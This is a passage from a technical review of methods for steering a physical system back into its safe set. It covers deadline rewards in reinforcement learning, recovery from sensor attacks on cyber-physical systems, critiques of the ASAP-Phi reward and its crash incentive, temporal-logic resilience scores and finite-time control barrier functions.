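| Motor, reach-avoid | 20 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 9.4 |
| Motor, reach-avoid | 30 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 16.0 |
| Attitude, reach | 15 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 8.8 |
| Attitude, reach | 20 | 81.6 | 76.1 | 7.8 |
| Attitude, reach | 30 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 10.2 |
| Attitude, reach-avoid | 15 | 62.7 | 54.0 | 7.0 |
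| Attitude, reach-avoid | 20 | 81.0 | 70.4 | 7.9 |
| Attitude, reach-avoid | 30 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 9.0 |

The deadline reward did best in every row, and its lead was largest when the deadline was tight. On attitude control, luck in the choice of 1,000 test starts could explain its 1.7-point lead at 30 steps, but not its 12-point lead at 15 steps.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between aiming for the deadline and aiming for speed. Their second proposition rules out this explanation if the systems are deterministic, as their definitions assume. From any start where some controller can meet the deadline, the fastest controller meets it too, so an ASAP policy would match or beat every figure in the table. The robustness policies must therefore have fallen short of the fastest policy, either because training hadn't finished or because their reward doesn't require maximum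 speed. Both explanations are plausible, since the gap on attitude control narrowed as training went on, and a plain robustness score can be higher for a slow path than for a quick one. The comparison also leaves out ASAP-Phi, the group's own reward for speed.

The gap may also arise because the deadline policies received the remaining time as an input, whereas the others apparently saw only the original state. Pardo and colleagues' results suggest that this input alone could make a difference. Training a policy on the robustness reward with the same input would show how much of the gap comes from the reward itself.

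The distance reward did too badly here to be a good basis for comparison. It scored 5.9% at the 15-step deadline, while a distance-based reward scored 87.0% at the same deadline in the group's 2023 motor test. The set-ups may differ, but such a large drop suggests a problem with this version of the reward.

The reach-avoid results on attitude control are also weak evidence about avoidance. The target is a ball of radius 0.8 around the origin, and the unsafe set is a ball of radius 0.3 whose centre is 0.2 from the origin. The unsafe set therefore lies inside the target, so a trajectory that starts outside the target will normally reach it before it can touch the unsafe set. This may explain why adding the unsafe set hardly changed the success rates.

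### Using the spare time

A deadline is more useful when the controller can use the spare time for something else. Aksaray and colleagues simulated a drone that had to pick up a package, deliver it and return to base, with 20 steps allowed for each leg. The drone also earned rewards for flying over areas worth monitoring, and it would miss most of them if it made its deliveries as fast as possible. They wanted it to collect as much reward as possible while completing its deliveries with at least a chosen probability in every episode, including the first.

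Their method doesn't need exact transition probabilities, but it does need to know which moves are possible and which outcome of each move has a probability of at least 1 − ε. Suppose the drone is d moves from finishing and has k steps left. If it heads straight for the finish, each step takes it one move closer with probability at least 1 − ε and otherwise at most one move further away. It finishes as long as no more than m steps go wrong, where m is (k − d)/2 rounded down. The chance of finishing is therefore at least

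Σ over i from 0 to m of C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i steps go wrong. For ε = 0.1 and d = 5, this is 0.95 with 9 steps left and 0.85 with 7. Before learning starts, the program removes every action that could leave the drone in a state where this bound is below the required probability. The drone learns freely among the remaining actions and heads straight for the finish when none remain.

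With a required probability of 70%, the drone completed its deliveries in 85.3% of 400,000 training episodes. A standard Q-learner rewarded only for completing them did so in 35.8% of as many episodes, because it had to discover the task by trial and error. More caution reduced the other rewards. At the least cautious setting, the drone completed 54.1% of deliveries and collected 205.8 per episode late in training, while at the most cautious it completed 99.0% and collected 130.6. Extending the deadline for each leg from 20 steps to 40 raised the reward per step from about 2.5 to 4.8.

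The method can't handle the cart's short route, because it assumes that no single move sets the system back by more than one step, but getting stuck sets the cart back forever. Its proof also has a gap, because the drone may use up spare time whenever it is ahead but can't always make up time when it falls behind. Suppose a cart is 3 moves from home with 7 steps left, and each move homeward works with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes it one move further away. The lower bound on its chance of getting home in time is 64.7%, so the program accepts this position if that is the requirement. Heading straight home would succeed 69.5% of the time. But if the first two moves work, the cart is 1 move from home with 5 steps left, and the program lets it turn back to collect a reward. If it always does so, its chance of getting home in time is 59.1%, below the requirement. In the drone tests, the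 success rate exceeded the requirement in every setting, probably because the bound usually underestimates the chance of success.

*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) avoids this problem by having the agent choose at the start of each episode whether to head straight for the goal. If the requirement is 70% and heading straight for the goal succeeds at least 95% of the time, the agent does so in 0.70/0.95, or about 74%, of episodes. In the other 26%, it is free to pursue rewards, and nothing enforces the deadline. That may be acceptable for parcels, but a cart outside its safe set needs protection in every episode. *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues, 2023) keeps the approach of removing unsafe actions but uses separate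 upper and lower bounds for each transition probability.

Newer methods also let the learner choose its schedule or how it balances cost and risk. *TGPO* (2025) divides an STL formula into subgoals and gives each one a specific time. The state includes a clock and a record of progress. After training, the program tries different schedules and keeps the one the critic rates highest. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the lowest-cost policy whose chance of success is above a threshold set by the user. If no policy can reach the threshold, it tries to raise the chance of success instead. The threshold applies to reaching the target at any time. If the state included a clock and late arrivals counted as failures, the same formulation could require the cart to be home by step 20 in 95% of runs while using as little battery as possible.

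## Recovering a system that has left its safe set

The cart may have left its safe set because a brake failed, or because an attacker fed its controller false position readings. In either case, the cart itself has to be brought back, and restarting the software won't do that. In *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define recovery as a procedure that starts while a running machine is outside a target condition and later brings it into that condition. The procedure doesn't have to keep the machine there, and the target can differ from the condition the machine was in before. For a car under attack, the target might be "parked on the shoulder of the road".

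Researchers have worked much more on detecting attacks than on responding to them. Lu and colleagues found only 30 relevant papers from 2014 to 2023. *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 32 surveys on the security of these systems, only 8 of which described any response to a detected attack.

### Why a late recovery is harder

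A machine under attack keeps drifting until the attack is detected. In one of the 2020 simulations, a vehicle turns by running its left and right wheels at different speeds. The controller tries to hold the difference at 1 metre per second, and the vehicle is safe up to 2.75. An attacker subtracts 1.5 from every reading, so the controller pushes the true difference towards 2.5. The alarm comes 1.6 seconds after the attack starts. By then, the recovery program limits recovery to only three control steps of 0.02 seconds each.

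The controller also loses track of where the machine is. If it can't trust the sensors, it has to start from the last good reading and work out what its own commands have done since. Suppose this calculation adds an error of up to ε at each step, and each step multiplies the existing error by up to a. Zhang and colleagues show that after n steps the error is at most

ε(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹).

For the cart, let ε be 5 centimetres. The table gives the largest possible error in metres.

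| Factor a | After 5 steps | After 15 steps | After 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.31 | 1.59 | 8.22 |

The safe set has a radius of 2 metres. To be certain of ending up inside it, the cart has to aim for a smaller circle, whose radius is 2 metres minus the possible error. With a = 1.1, that radius is 1.69 metres on the short route and 0.41 metres on the long one. The step count starts at the last good reading, though, so a detection delay of four steps raises it to 19 on the long route. The error could then reach 2.56 metres, and a route that always works with good sensors is no longer guaranteed to work. The simulated vehicle has a factor of about 0.85 instead, so old errors fade and the estimate stays accurate.

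### Planning the way back with a model

In 2018, Kong and colleagues proposed checkpointing, which keeps a good reading available. The program holds recent readings in a sliding window whose length equals the detector's delay. Readings inside the window might be false, so the program doesn't use them yet. Once a reading has left the window without an alarm, the program stores it as trustworthy and deletes older ones it no longer needs. When the alarm sounds, the program uses a model of the machine to estimate the current state from the stored one. If the cart was last known to be 1 metre from the centre and has since received four commands to move outward 1 metre each, the estimate is 5 metres, whatever the sensor reads.

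According to *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), calculating the state of a linear system from its recorded commands gives a better prediction when sensors are faulty than a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a model with incoming readings. The calculation assumes that the motors carried out those commands, so an attack on the motors would make the prediction wrong.

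Kong and colleagues then passed the estimate to the machine's ordinary controller. Lu and colleagues call this shallow recovery, as opposed to deep recovery, in which a separate controller takes over. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2020 for a separate controller because the ordinary one does not guarantee that the machine will stay safe on the way back or return in time.

Their program first estimates a deadline. From the last good reading, it computes the set of states the machine could be in at each future step, and stops when that set first touches the unsafe set. The deadline D is the step before. This prediction requires future commands, which don't exist yet, so the program assumes either zero or a repeat of the current command, and may take the later of the two resulting deadlines. That sounds careless for an estimate meant to be conservative. But the deadline only fixes the length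 of the plan, and the plan has its own safety conditions. The program looks for commands u₁, …, u_D such that

- each state follows from the last by the linear model xᵢ₊₁ = Axᵢ + Buᵢ₊₁,
- every state on the way is safe,
- the final state x_D is in the target set.

If linear inequalities define the safe and target sets, the recovery problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Before planning, the method shrinks both sets to allow for errors in the model and the starting state.

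Finding the shortest plan would mean trying plans of one step, then two, then three, and so on. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by requiring that, for each state in the target set, some constant command can hold the machine there. Any shorter plan can then be extended to the deadline of D steps by holding the machine in place, so the program only has to check plans of length D. The resulting plan meets the deadline but may not be the fastest. In a test on an electrical circuit, the recovery controller drove the voltage too low before bringing it back just in time, because nothing in the program penalized the detour.

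The method brought the system back in all 15 simulated attacks, which covered five systems and three ways of falsifying the readings. Computing a plan took 0.7 to 11 milliseconds, at most 55% of a control step. The plans lasted 0.06 to 2 seconds, while the attacks had gone undetected for 1.1 to 4 seconds. In every test, the detection delay was at least twice as long as the recovery. The experimenters chose those delays, but if real detectors are similar, earlier detection could reduce harm more than faster recovery would. The guarantee requires a good estimate of when the attack began, and sometimes no plan exists.

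*Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) lists faults in the 2020 method. The machine oscillated on its way back, nothing kept it in the target set afterwards, and the method ignored the time needed to compute the plan. The new method predicts where the machine will be when the new commands are ready, then minimises a sum of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. A cart 6 metres from the target adds 36 to such a sum at each step, while a cart 1 metre away adds 1, so minimising the sum discourages staying far away. The plan must still meet the deadline, and it now also keeps the machine in the target set for a period.

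In the later paper *Real-Time Data-Predictive Attack-Recovery for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) claim similar guarantees of safety, timely return and a limited stay, but the controller needs different information: the data must be enough to identify which sensors the attacker has compromised. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) treats identifying those sensors as a separate step between detection and recovery.

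Attackers can also target the motors or the software. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) models a machine as a set of discrete states joined by events, and looks for a path to a region where the attacker can no longer interfere. It rejects paths that would expose the machine to further attacks, which may rule out the shortest one. Li, Wang and Zhang's *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* starts from the usual response to a detected software violation, crashing the program, which would leave a moving machine with nothing controlling it.

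### Learning the way back

Without a model, a program has to learn from data. *Recovery-by-Learning* (2021) proposed this for recovering from sensor attacks because earlier methods relied on knowing in advance how the system behaves. Two years later, Liu and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had addressed recovery with unknown dynamics, but the 2021 paper already had.

One option is to learn a model and then plan with it. Lu and colleagues describe a test on a simulated power grid in which the controller had incorrect information about which line an attacker had disabled. The controller relieved an overloaded line when it planned with a learned model, but not when it planned with the supplied one.

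The other option is to learn the policy directly. In one system from the same survey, a learned policy adds corrections to the commands of a quadcopter's ordinary controller. Its reward is

1 / ((stability cost + control cost)² + a small constant),

which is always positive. ASAP-Phi, the method that pays a bonus at every step inside the target, instead learns a policy that replaces the ordinary controller.

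ASAP-Phi's policy takes the current state as its input. During a sensor attack, the controller doesn't have that state, and predicting it from an earlier reading requires the kind of model that ASAP-Phi was supposed to make unnecessary. A learned estimator could supply the state, but Liu and colleagues neither include one nor simulate an attack. They start each system in a random state and let the policy steer it to the target. They acknowledge that specific attacks may require changes to the method. The current method covers only the last stage of recovery, after something else has detected the attack and determined the system's state.

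### Ending the episode at an obstacle

Liu and colleagues handle collisions in ASAP-Phi only by ending the episode, so a cart that crashes receives no more bonuses but also no more negative scores. Suppose the score is −1 at every step outside the safe set, the bonus is 10 at every step inside, and there is no discounting. A cart that reaches the safe set at step 15 of 30 collects −15 + 160 = 145, whereas hitting the obstacle at step 3 would give it −3. But if a cart has 20 steps left and can't reach the safe set in that time, driving on adds −20 to its total, so crashing gives a higher return, provided the critic assigns no value to anything after the episode ends.

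Some carts that could barely arrive would also get a higher return by crashing. Arriving at step 29 gives −29 + 20 = −9, which is worse than the −3 from crashing at step 3. Raising the bonus above 27 makes even an arrival at step 30 better than that crash. A larger bonus doesn't help a cart that can't arrive, because that cart never receives it.

Another possible problem is that the critic may not receive a signal that an episode has ended. Learning code normally sends it a flag that means "nothing follows", but the published pseudocode for ASAP-Phi passes only the state, the action, the next state and the reward. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would add the critic's estimate of the future reward for a cart inside the obstacle. The critic has never trained on that value, because the loop stops before any update from there. A neural network would extrapolate it from nearby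 states, and if the obstacle lies between the cart and home, the estimate could make driving through the obstacle look like progress. The experiments used a standard software library that handles such flags, so the incentive to crash is the more likely problem in practice.

Pardo and colleagues recommend treating a time limit as an interruption when it isn't part of the task. Doing so with the 30-step limit would remove much of the incentive to crash, because the critic would count rewards beyond step 30. With a discount factor of 0.99, crashing would be the better choice only for carts that are more than about 238 steps from home or have no way home. Carts with no way home still matter, because a crew can fetch an intact cart from the wrong part of the floor but can't undo a collision.

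The designer could also add a collision penalty larger than the most the cart could lose by driving on. In this example the penalty would have to exceed 20, or 100 if the losses continue forever at a discount factor of 0.99. The same group's deadline reward from 2024 includes a penalty, but it gives every late run and every collision the same total of −10, so a cart that is certain to be late has no incentive either to crash or to avoid crashing.

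A cart that can get home may instead risk hitting the obstacle, if the short route passes close to it. If the probability of a collision is 1 − p, the break-even point is the same as for getting stuck, p = 0.615 when only the bonuses count. ASAP-Phi would therefore favor the short route to save ten steps at a collision risk of up to 38%, although its stated aim is to always avoid the obstacle.

### Avoidance as a constraint

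Manganaris and colleagues call both ending the episode and adding penalties "brittle and ineffective in complex domains". Their 2025 method keeps avoidance out of the reward and allows only actions whose predicted worst future safety value is above a limit, normally 0.

For the cart, heading into the obstacle has a negative safety value, so the policy rules it out even when little reward is left to lose. Among the remaining actions, the discounted reward still favours a quick arrival.

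Constrained methods more commonly add up safety costs over time. Manganaris and colleagues use the minimum instead because a single violation makes a run unsafe, and because it is easier to learn whether a number will ever be negative than to predict a long sum. A limit of 0 also means the same thing in every task, whereas a limit on a sum has to be set according to the size of the costs.

When outcomes are random, however, the constraint applies to the expected minimum. Suppose the short route keeps a safety value of at least 0.9 in 60% of runs and ends in a collision worth −1 in the other 40%. The expected minimum is at least 0.54 − 0.40 = 0.14, so the route passes. If the safety value is 1 for safe and −1 for unsafe, a limit of L allows a collision probability of up to (1 − L)/2. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of collision has to set the limit to at least 0.98. The selection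 rule also doesn't define what to do when no action passes, which could easily happen once a machine has left its safe set.

### Avoidance as a worst-case value

Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, replace the sum of rewards itself. Let r be positive inside the target and q positive when the cart is clear of the obstacle. For a deterministic system, the value of a state is

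the maximum, over action sequences and arrival times t, of min(r at step t, the lowest q up to step t).

This is positive exactly when the cart can reach the target without touching the obstacle on the way. A bonus after arrival can't make up for a collision because nothing is added together.

For the goal "get home and never touch the obstacle", scoring the two parts separately and taking the smaller number can be too optimistic. One action sequence might get the cart home and another might avoid the obstacle forever, with no sequence that does both. Sharpless and colleagues therefore change the target to the states in the safe set from which the cart can still avoid the obstacle forever. A cart that enters the safe set so fast that it will slide into a shelf on the far side hasn't reached this target.

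The value above doesn't depend on when the cart arrives. Time pressure comes back through the discounted version that the method uses for learning:

V = (1 − γ) min(r, q) + γ min(max(r, V⁺), q),

where V⁺ is the best value available one step later. If r and q are either 1 or −1, a cart that is k steps from home on a clear path has the value 2γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.90 for the short route and 0.72 for the long one, if both are certain to work. As γ approaches 1, both values approach 1 and the preference for speed disappears, just as it does with a single bonus on arrival.

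A cart that can't get home has the value −1 whether it crashes or not. Graded scores can even favour a crash. Suppose the cart can get within 4 metres of the centre by clipping the obstacle, which scores −2 for the target and −0.5 for the obstacle, or within 5 metres by staying clear, which scores −3 for the target. The value is the smaller score, −2 in the first case and −3 in the second, so the cart clips the obstacle. The method also learns a separate policy for "always avoid" when that is part of the goal, and a designer could switch to it whenever the value of the whole goal is negative.

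Sharpless and colleagues tested their method on simulated tasks with up to 39 state variables, where it succeeded more often than four alternatives. They also ran it on small drones working with a four-legged robot. In a delivery task, the drones kept visiting new locations and returning to the robot for supplies without crashing or entering a no-fly zone. None of these tasks involved recovering from a fault. The method does not minimise a running cost, such as time or energy, and its equations become inequalities when outcomes are random.

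### How well ASAP-Phi worked

Liu and colleagues tested ASAP-Phi on four simulated systems: a motor that must turn to a given angle, a bicycle, a rotating rigid body whose attitude the controller must correct, and a jointed swimmer. They trained each policy with soft actor-critic for 1 to 6 million steps, then started it from 1,000 random states. A run succeeded if it reached the target within a time tolerance and, in the reach-avoid tasks, didn't touch the obstacle first. They compared the bonus with two other rewards, the plain robustness score and one based on distances to the target and the obstacle.

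The table gives success rates in per cent at the longest and shortest tolerances, which were 30 and 15 steps, or 50 and 30 for the swimmer.

| Task | ASAP-Phi | Robustness reward | Distance reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor, reach | 97.4 / 89.0 | 83.5 / 59.2 | 35.5 / 29.2 |
| Motor, reach-avoid | 97.8 / 84.9 | 82.1 / 79.4 | 95.3 / 87.0 |
| Bicycle, reach | 92.8 / 74.4 | 80.6 / 72.6 | 78.4 / 65.4 |
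| Bicycle, reach-avoid | 91.0 / 65.1 | 86.4 / 65.5 | 27.6 / 25.3 |
| Attitude, reach | 93.9 / 55.7 | 75.1 / 52.2 | 21.1 / 15.6 |
| Attitude, reach-avoid | 92.0 / 52.0 | 73.6 / 51.9 | 12.7 / 10.7 |
| Swimmer, reach | 62.6 / 52.0 | 58.4 / 47.4 | 42.5 / 34.1 |
| Swimmer, reach-avoid | 64.1 / 53.0 | 57.2 / 46.0 | 6.5 / 4.8 |

Counting those at a middle tolerance, ASAP-Phi came first in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the other two, both reach-avoid tasks at 15 steps, the distance reward won by 2.1 points on the motor and the robustness reward won by 0.4 on the bicycle. Both margins are small enough to be due to chance in the choice of starts.

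These success rates estimate P(T ≤ n), the chance of arriving within n steps, averaged over the starting states, so they are better evidence of speed than the paper's own definition of an ASAP policy would provide. But on the bicycle and attitude tasks, the method's lead over the robustness reward is large at 30 steps and almost gone at 15. On attitude reach, it shrinks from 18.8 points to 3.5. One might expect a method designed for speed to lead most when time is short. Perhaps many starting states are too far away for any policy to arrive in 15 steps, but the experiments don't include a fastest-possible controller that could test this.

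Differences between training runs could also explain part of the results. With the robustness reward, the motor reached its target within 15 steps in 59.2% of runs without an obstacle and 79.4% with one. An obstacle can't make the task easier, so the 20-point rise must come from training or from a difference in the reward. Most of ASAP-Phi's leads are smaller than that. The table gives only one figure per method and doesn't show how much it varies over repeated training.

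The distance reward is a poor baseline on some tasks. It subtracts a multiple of the distance to the target and adds a multiple of the distance to the obstacle. In the attitude task, the obstacle lies inside the target, so the two distances rise and fall almost together. Depending on the weights, the two terms may nearly cancel and give the learner little reward for approaching the target.

The obstacles are weak tests in other ways. The bicycle's obstacle overlaps its target, although the method assumes the two sets are separate. The motor's obstacle is a ball of radius 0.2 around a state with a given angle, zero speed and zero current. A motor that turns through that angle faster than 0.2 radians per second never enters the ball, so it only has to avoid stopping there. This may be why adding obstacles changed ASAP-Phi's success rates by less than two percentage points at the longest tolerance.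 Liu and colleagues also count collisions and late arrivals together as failures, so their figures can't show whether any policy learned to hit the obstacle.

### Other algorithms and greedy rules

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with four other actor-critic algorithms and concluded that ASAP-Phi is insensitive to the choice of algorithm, but their figures for the reach tasks are inconsistent with this conclusion. The tolerance was 30 steps for the motor, 20 for the bicycle and attitude tasks, and 50 for the swimmer.

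| Algorithm | Motor | Bicycle | Attitude | Swimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC (soft actor-critic) | 97.4 | 83.0 | 75.6 | 62.6 |
| TD3 | 99.0 | 76.8 | 78.4 | 62.8 |
| DDPG | 99.6 | 75.8 | 62.7 | 11.5 |
| PPO | 37.8 | 79.9 | 65.0 | 15.2 |
| A2C | 56.8 | 37.8 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

On the swimmer, the success rate ranged from 42.5% to 62.6% when the reward was changed, and from 0.6% to 62.8% when the algorithm was changed. A2C and PPO may have needed more training, because they learn only from recent experience, whereas the other three algorithms store old steps and reuse them. Even if the theorem about optimal policies were sound, it wouldn't explain the differences between algorithms, because it doesn't cover how close an algorithm gets to the optimum.

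They also tried two greedy methods on the motor's reach task. Forcing the motor to move closer to the target at every step succeeded in 67.6% of runs. Writing the same idea as an STL formula and training on that succeeded in 55.3%. The greedy methods do poorly here because the target is a point in a space of angle, speed and current, so the motor can get farther from it by starting to turn the right way. A motor at rest with 1.57 radians to turn is 1.57 units from the target. Once it is turning toward the target at 2 radians per second, it is about 2.5 units away. Combining the greedy methods with ASAP-Phi's bonus raised success above 95%, about the same as the bonus alone.

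The published figures don't include an average recovery time, and the success rates give only a range for it. If a run that hasn't arrived by step 30 counts as 30 steps, ASAP-Phi's average on attitude reach is between 8.7 and 20.1 steps, and the robustness reward's is between 11.4 and 21.2. These ranges overlap too much to show which is faster on average.

All the tests ran in simulation, and none compared ASAP-Phi with a plain penalty of 1 for each step until the system returns to its safe set. That comparison would be easy to run and would help show whether ASAP-Phi's robustness scores are worth using, since they both guide the system back and give it an incentive to crash.

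## Returning to the safe set and staying there

The number of steps until arrival does not reflect how fast a system is moving when it arrives. Suppose a cart is at rest 1 metre from a mark on a straight track, and its motor can accelerate or brake by up to 1 metre per second squared. If the cart accelerates all the way, it reaches the mark after √2 ≈ 1.41 seconds, moving at 1.41 metres per second, and travels another metre past the mark before it can stop. The fastest way to arrive at rest is to accelerate for the first half metre and brake for the second, which takes 2 seconds.

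If only the first arrival counts, reaching the mark in 1.41 seconds is better than reaching it in 2. But a policy that always takes the quickest way to the mark never stays there. It swings back and forth, passing the mark every 2.83 seconds. ASAP-Phi's proof avoids this problem by assuming that a system can stay in its target once it has arrived.

A wider target makes it easier to stay inside. A cart that accelerates from rest all the way to the near edge needs the same distance again to stop, so the target must be at least that wide. The safe set in the running example is 4 metres across. A cart starting 1 metre outside can accelerate fully until it enters and still stop in time. A cart starting 6 metres outside that does the same enters after 3.46 seconds but overshoots the far edge. If it instead brakes for the last metre before the near edge, it enters after 3.50 seconds and can just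 stop inside. Braking early adds only 0.03 seconds, but training a policy solely to enter quickly still favours the approach that overshoots.

One remedy is to include speed in the target. With this motor, a cart moving at v metres per second needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the target becomes the positions and speeds for which v²/2 is at most the distance to the far edge. The other remedy is to make staying in the safe set part of the goal.

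### Recovery within one bound, durability for another

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from a self-driving car that a neighbouring vehicle crowds out of its lane. "Always in the lane" is false after one brief departure, while "eventually in the lane" is true even if the car leaves again at once. What the designer wants is a quick return followed by a long stay, which they call resilience. For a property φ, they write it in signal temporal logic as

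¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

This means that φ is false until some step no later than α (the recovery bound) and then holds for at least β steps (the durability bound).

A trace satisfies the simpler formula F[0,α] G[0,β) φ if any stay of at least β steps begins by step α, even after a failed attempt. Suppose the cart enters its safe set at step 5, rolls out at step 8 and returns for good at step 12. With α = 15 and β = 10, the cart's trace satisfies the simpler formula but not the resilience formula, because the first stay lasted only 3 steps. Counting only the first return gives every trace a single recovery time and a single durability. A designer who also cares about later returns can put "always" in front of the resilience formula.

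The score of a trace is a pair of numbers:

(α − recovery time, length of stay − β).

The first measures how early the cart returned, and the second measures how much longer than necessary it stayed. In the earlier example of two carts, with α = 10 and β = 10, one cart races in at step 5 and rolls out at step 8, and the other enters slowly at step 7 and stays until the episode ends at step 30.

| Cart | Returns at step | Length of first stay | Score |
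| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast entry | 5 | 3 | (5, −7) |
| Slow entry | 7 | 23 | (3, 13) |

Comparing the numbers one by one doesn't rank these carts, since the first is better on recovery and the second on durability. But only the slow cart meets both bounds, so Chen, Lin and colleagues compare the signs first. They count each positive number as +1 and each negative number as −1 and prefer the pair with the higher total, which puts the slow cart ahead by 2 to 0.

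The signs of the two numbers in a score don't always show which recovery is better. Suppose one cart returns at step 8 and stays for 15 steps, scoring (2, 5), while another returns at step 7 and stays for 13, scoring (3, 3). Both meet both bounds, and the formula doesn't specify how many steps of durability one step of earlier recovery is worth. A formula that accepts either of two such recoveries therefore keeps both pairs as its score. "Always resilient" likewise keeps all the worst pairs that don't beat one another. A reward for each step of the first stay would favor the first cart, by 15 steps to 13, but only because it fixes a tradeoff between recovery time and durability that the designer may never have considered.

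The ranking has a flaw at the bounds. A cart that returns at exactly step 10 and stays for exactly 10 steps satisfies the formula, but its score is (0, 0), whose signs total 0, so it ties with the cart that returned quickly and then left again.

The end of the trace causes another problem. In one test, a simulated drone carried packages to two rooftops, with both bounds set to 4 seconds. On the way up it repeatedly came within 1.5 metres of a building, and its worst recovery took a quarter of a second too long, which is useful to know. But "always resilient" also gave the drone a durability of −4 for height, even though it never exceeded its limit of 120 metres. This happened because no time remains after the last instant of the flight in which to stay below the limit. Checking for resilience only until 4 seconds before the end would remove this false alarm.

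Later work uses the scores to choose controls as well as to judge them. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) relies on the ranking to find an optimally resilient control strategy. *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures recovery and persistence in distance instead of time. The results are again sets of pairs, because some routes recover sooner and others persist longer.

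### One condition for returning and staying

A resilience score judges a trace after the event. A control barrier function restricts what the controller may do at each moment, and a single condition can cover both the return and the stay. It uses a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the cart, h can be 2 − d, the robustness score of "safe". The usual condition is

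dh/dt ≥ −kh,

where k is a positive rate. Inside the set, h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches 0, so the cart can't cross the boundary. Outside, −kh is positive and h has to rise.

For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on the control. A small optimisation at each moment can then find the control that satisfies the condition with the least effort, or with the least change to another controller's output.

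The condition was designed for staying inside, and it is weak on return. A controller that does only the minimum follows dh/dt = −kh. Starting 1 metre outside with k = 1, it gives

h = −e⁻ᵗ,

which is −0.368 after 1 second, −0.135 after 2 and −0.007 after 5. The cart gets as close to the boundary as anyone could ask, but it never reaches it, so "eventually safe" is false on this trace.

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) prove the general version in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. If the condition holds in a region around the safe set, the set is asymptotically stable, so a system pushed out of it converges back towards it. If a small disturbance persists, the system converges to a slightly larger set instead. Suppose a draught pushes the cart outward at 0.1 metres per second. With the minimal controller at k = 1, the cart comes to rest 10 centimetres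 outside the safe set, where the controller's correction cancels the draught. Even a cart that starts inside drifts towards that point. This matters in practice because noise and modelling errors can force a system out of a set that it should in theory never leave (*Control Barrier Functions*, 2019).

### Reaching the boundary in finite time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Correct Composition of Coordinated Behaviors Using Control Barrier Certificates*, needed a firm arrival time. Their robots carried out a sequence of group manoeuvres, each with a fixed starting time, and certain pairs of robots had to be within communication range when a manoeuvre began. Getting ever closer to that range wasn't enough. Outside the set, they replaced the linear condition with

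dh/dt ≥ γ|h|^ρ,

where γ is a positive rate (not a discount factor here) and the exponent ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. The system then enters the set within

|h₀|^(1−ρ) / (γ(1 − ρ))

seconds, where h₀ is the starting value of h. A matching condition inside the set keeps it there.

With ρ = ½, γ = 1 and h₀ = −1, the bound is 2 seconds. The minimal controller follows h = −(1 − t/2)², so h is −0.25 after 1 second and 0 after 2. The difference comes from how the conditions behave near the boundary. One centimetre away, the linear condition requires a speed of only 1 centimetre per second, while the square-root condition requires 10.

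A finite arrival time makes these conditions suitable for temporal logic. In *Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Finite Time Control Barrier Certificates*, Srinivasan, Coogan and Egerstedt (2018) turn a linear temporal logic formula into a list of tasks of the form "reach this set without leaving that one", some done once and the rest repeated forever. Where several regions have to be reached at the same time, they require only a weighted sum of the functions h to rise, not each function. This allows more controls, since one robot can give way while another advances. But it guarantees only arrival, because once every robot is in place, one h can still fall below 0 while another rises.

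The finite-time bound still depends on the start. At the same settings it is 20 seconds from h₀ = −100 and 200 seconds from −10,000. Garg, Arabi and Panagou (2019), in *Fixed-time control under spatiotemporal and input constraints*, use a condition with a bound that covers every start. Let V be the amount by which the system is outside its target, so that V = −h for the cart. They require

dV/dt ≤ −aVᵖ − bV^q, with p between 0 and 1 and q above 1.

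The first term brings the system across the boundary in finite time, as before. The second term is very large far from the safe set, so it quickly brings the system close even from a distant start. The time to reach the safe set is at most 1/(a(1 − p)) + 1/(b(q − 1)). For a = b = 1, p = ½ and q = 3/2, this bound is 4 seconds. The minimal controller in this case takes exactly 2 arctan √V₀ seconds, which never exceeds π, or about 3.14 seconds.

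### Aiming slightly inside

There is a simpler way to get a finite time, and it keeps the linear condition. If the controller aims for h = r, a little inside the set, it converges to r without ever reaching it, but it crosses h = 0 on the way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, develop this idea for general control systems, having taken it from work on planning with diffusion models. The crossing time is

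(1/k) × ln((r − h₀) / r).

For a margin of 0.1, k = 1 and h₀ = −1, the return takes ln 11 ≈ 2.4 seconds. So the linear condition fails to ensure a return in finite time largely because the controller targets the boundary of the safe set rather than a point inside it.

The table compares the minimal controllers at these settings. The last column gives the speed at which each must set off from 100 metres outside the safe set.

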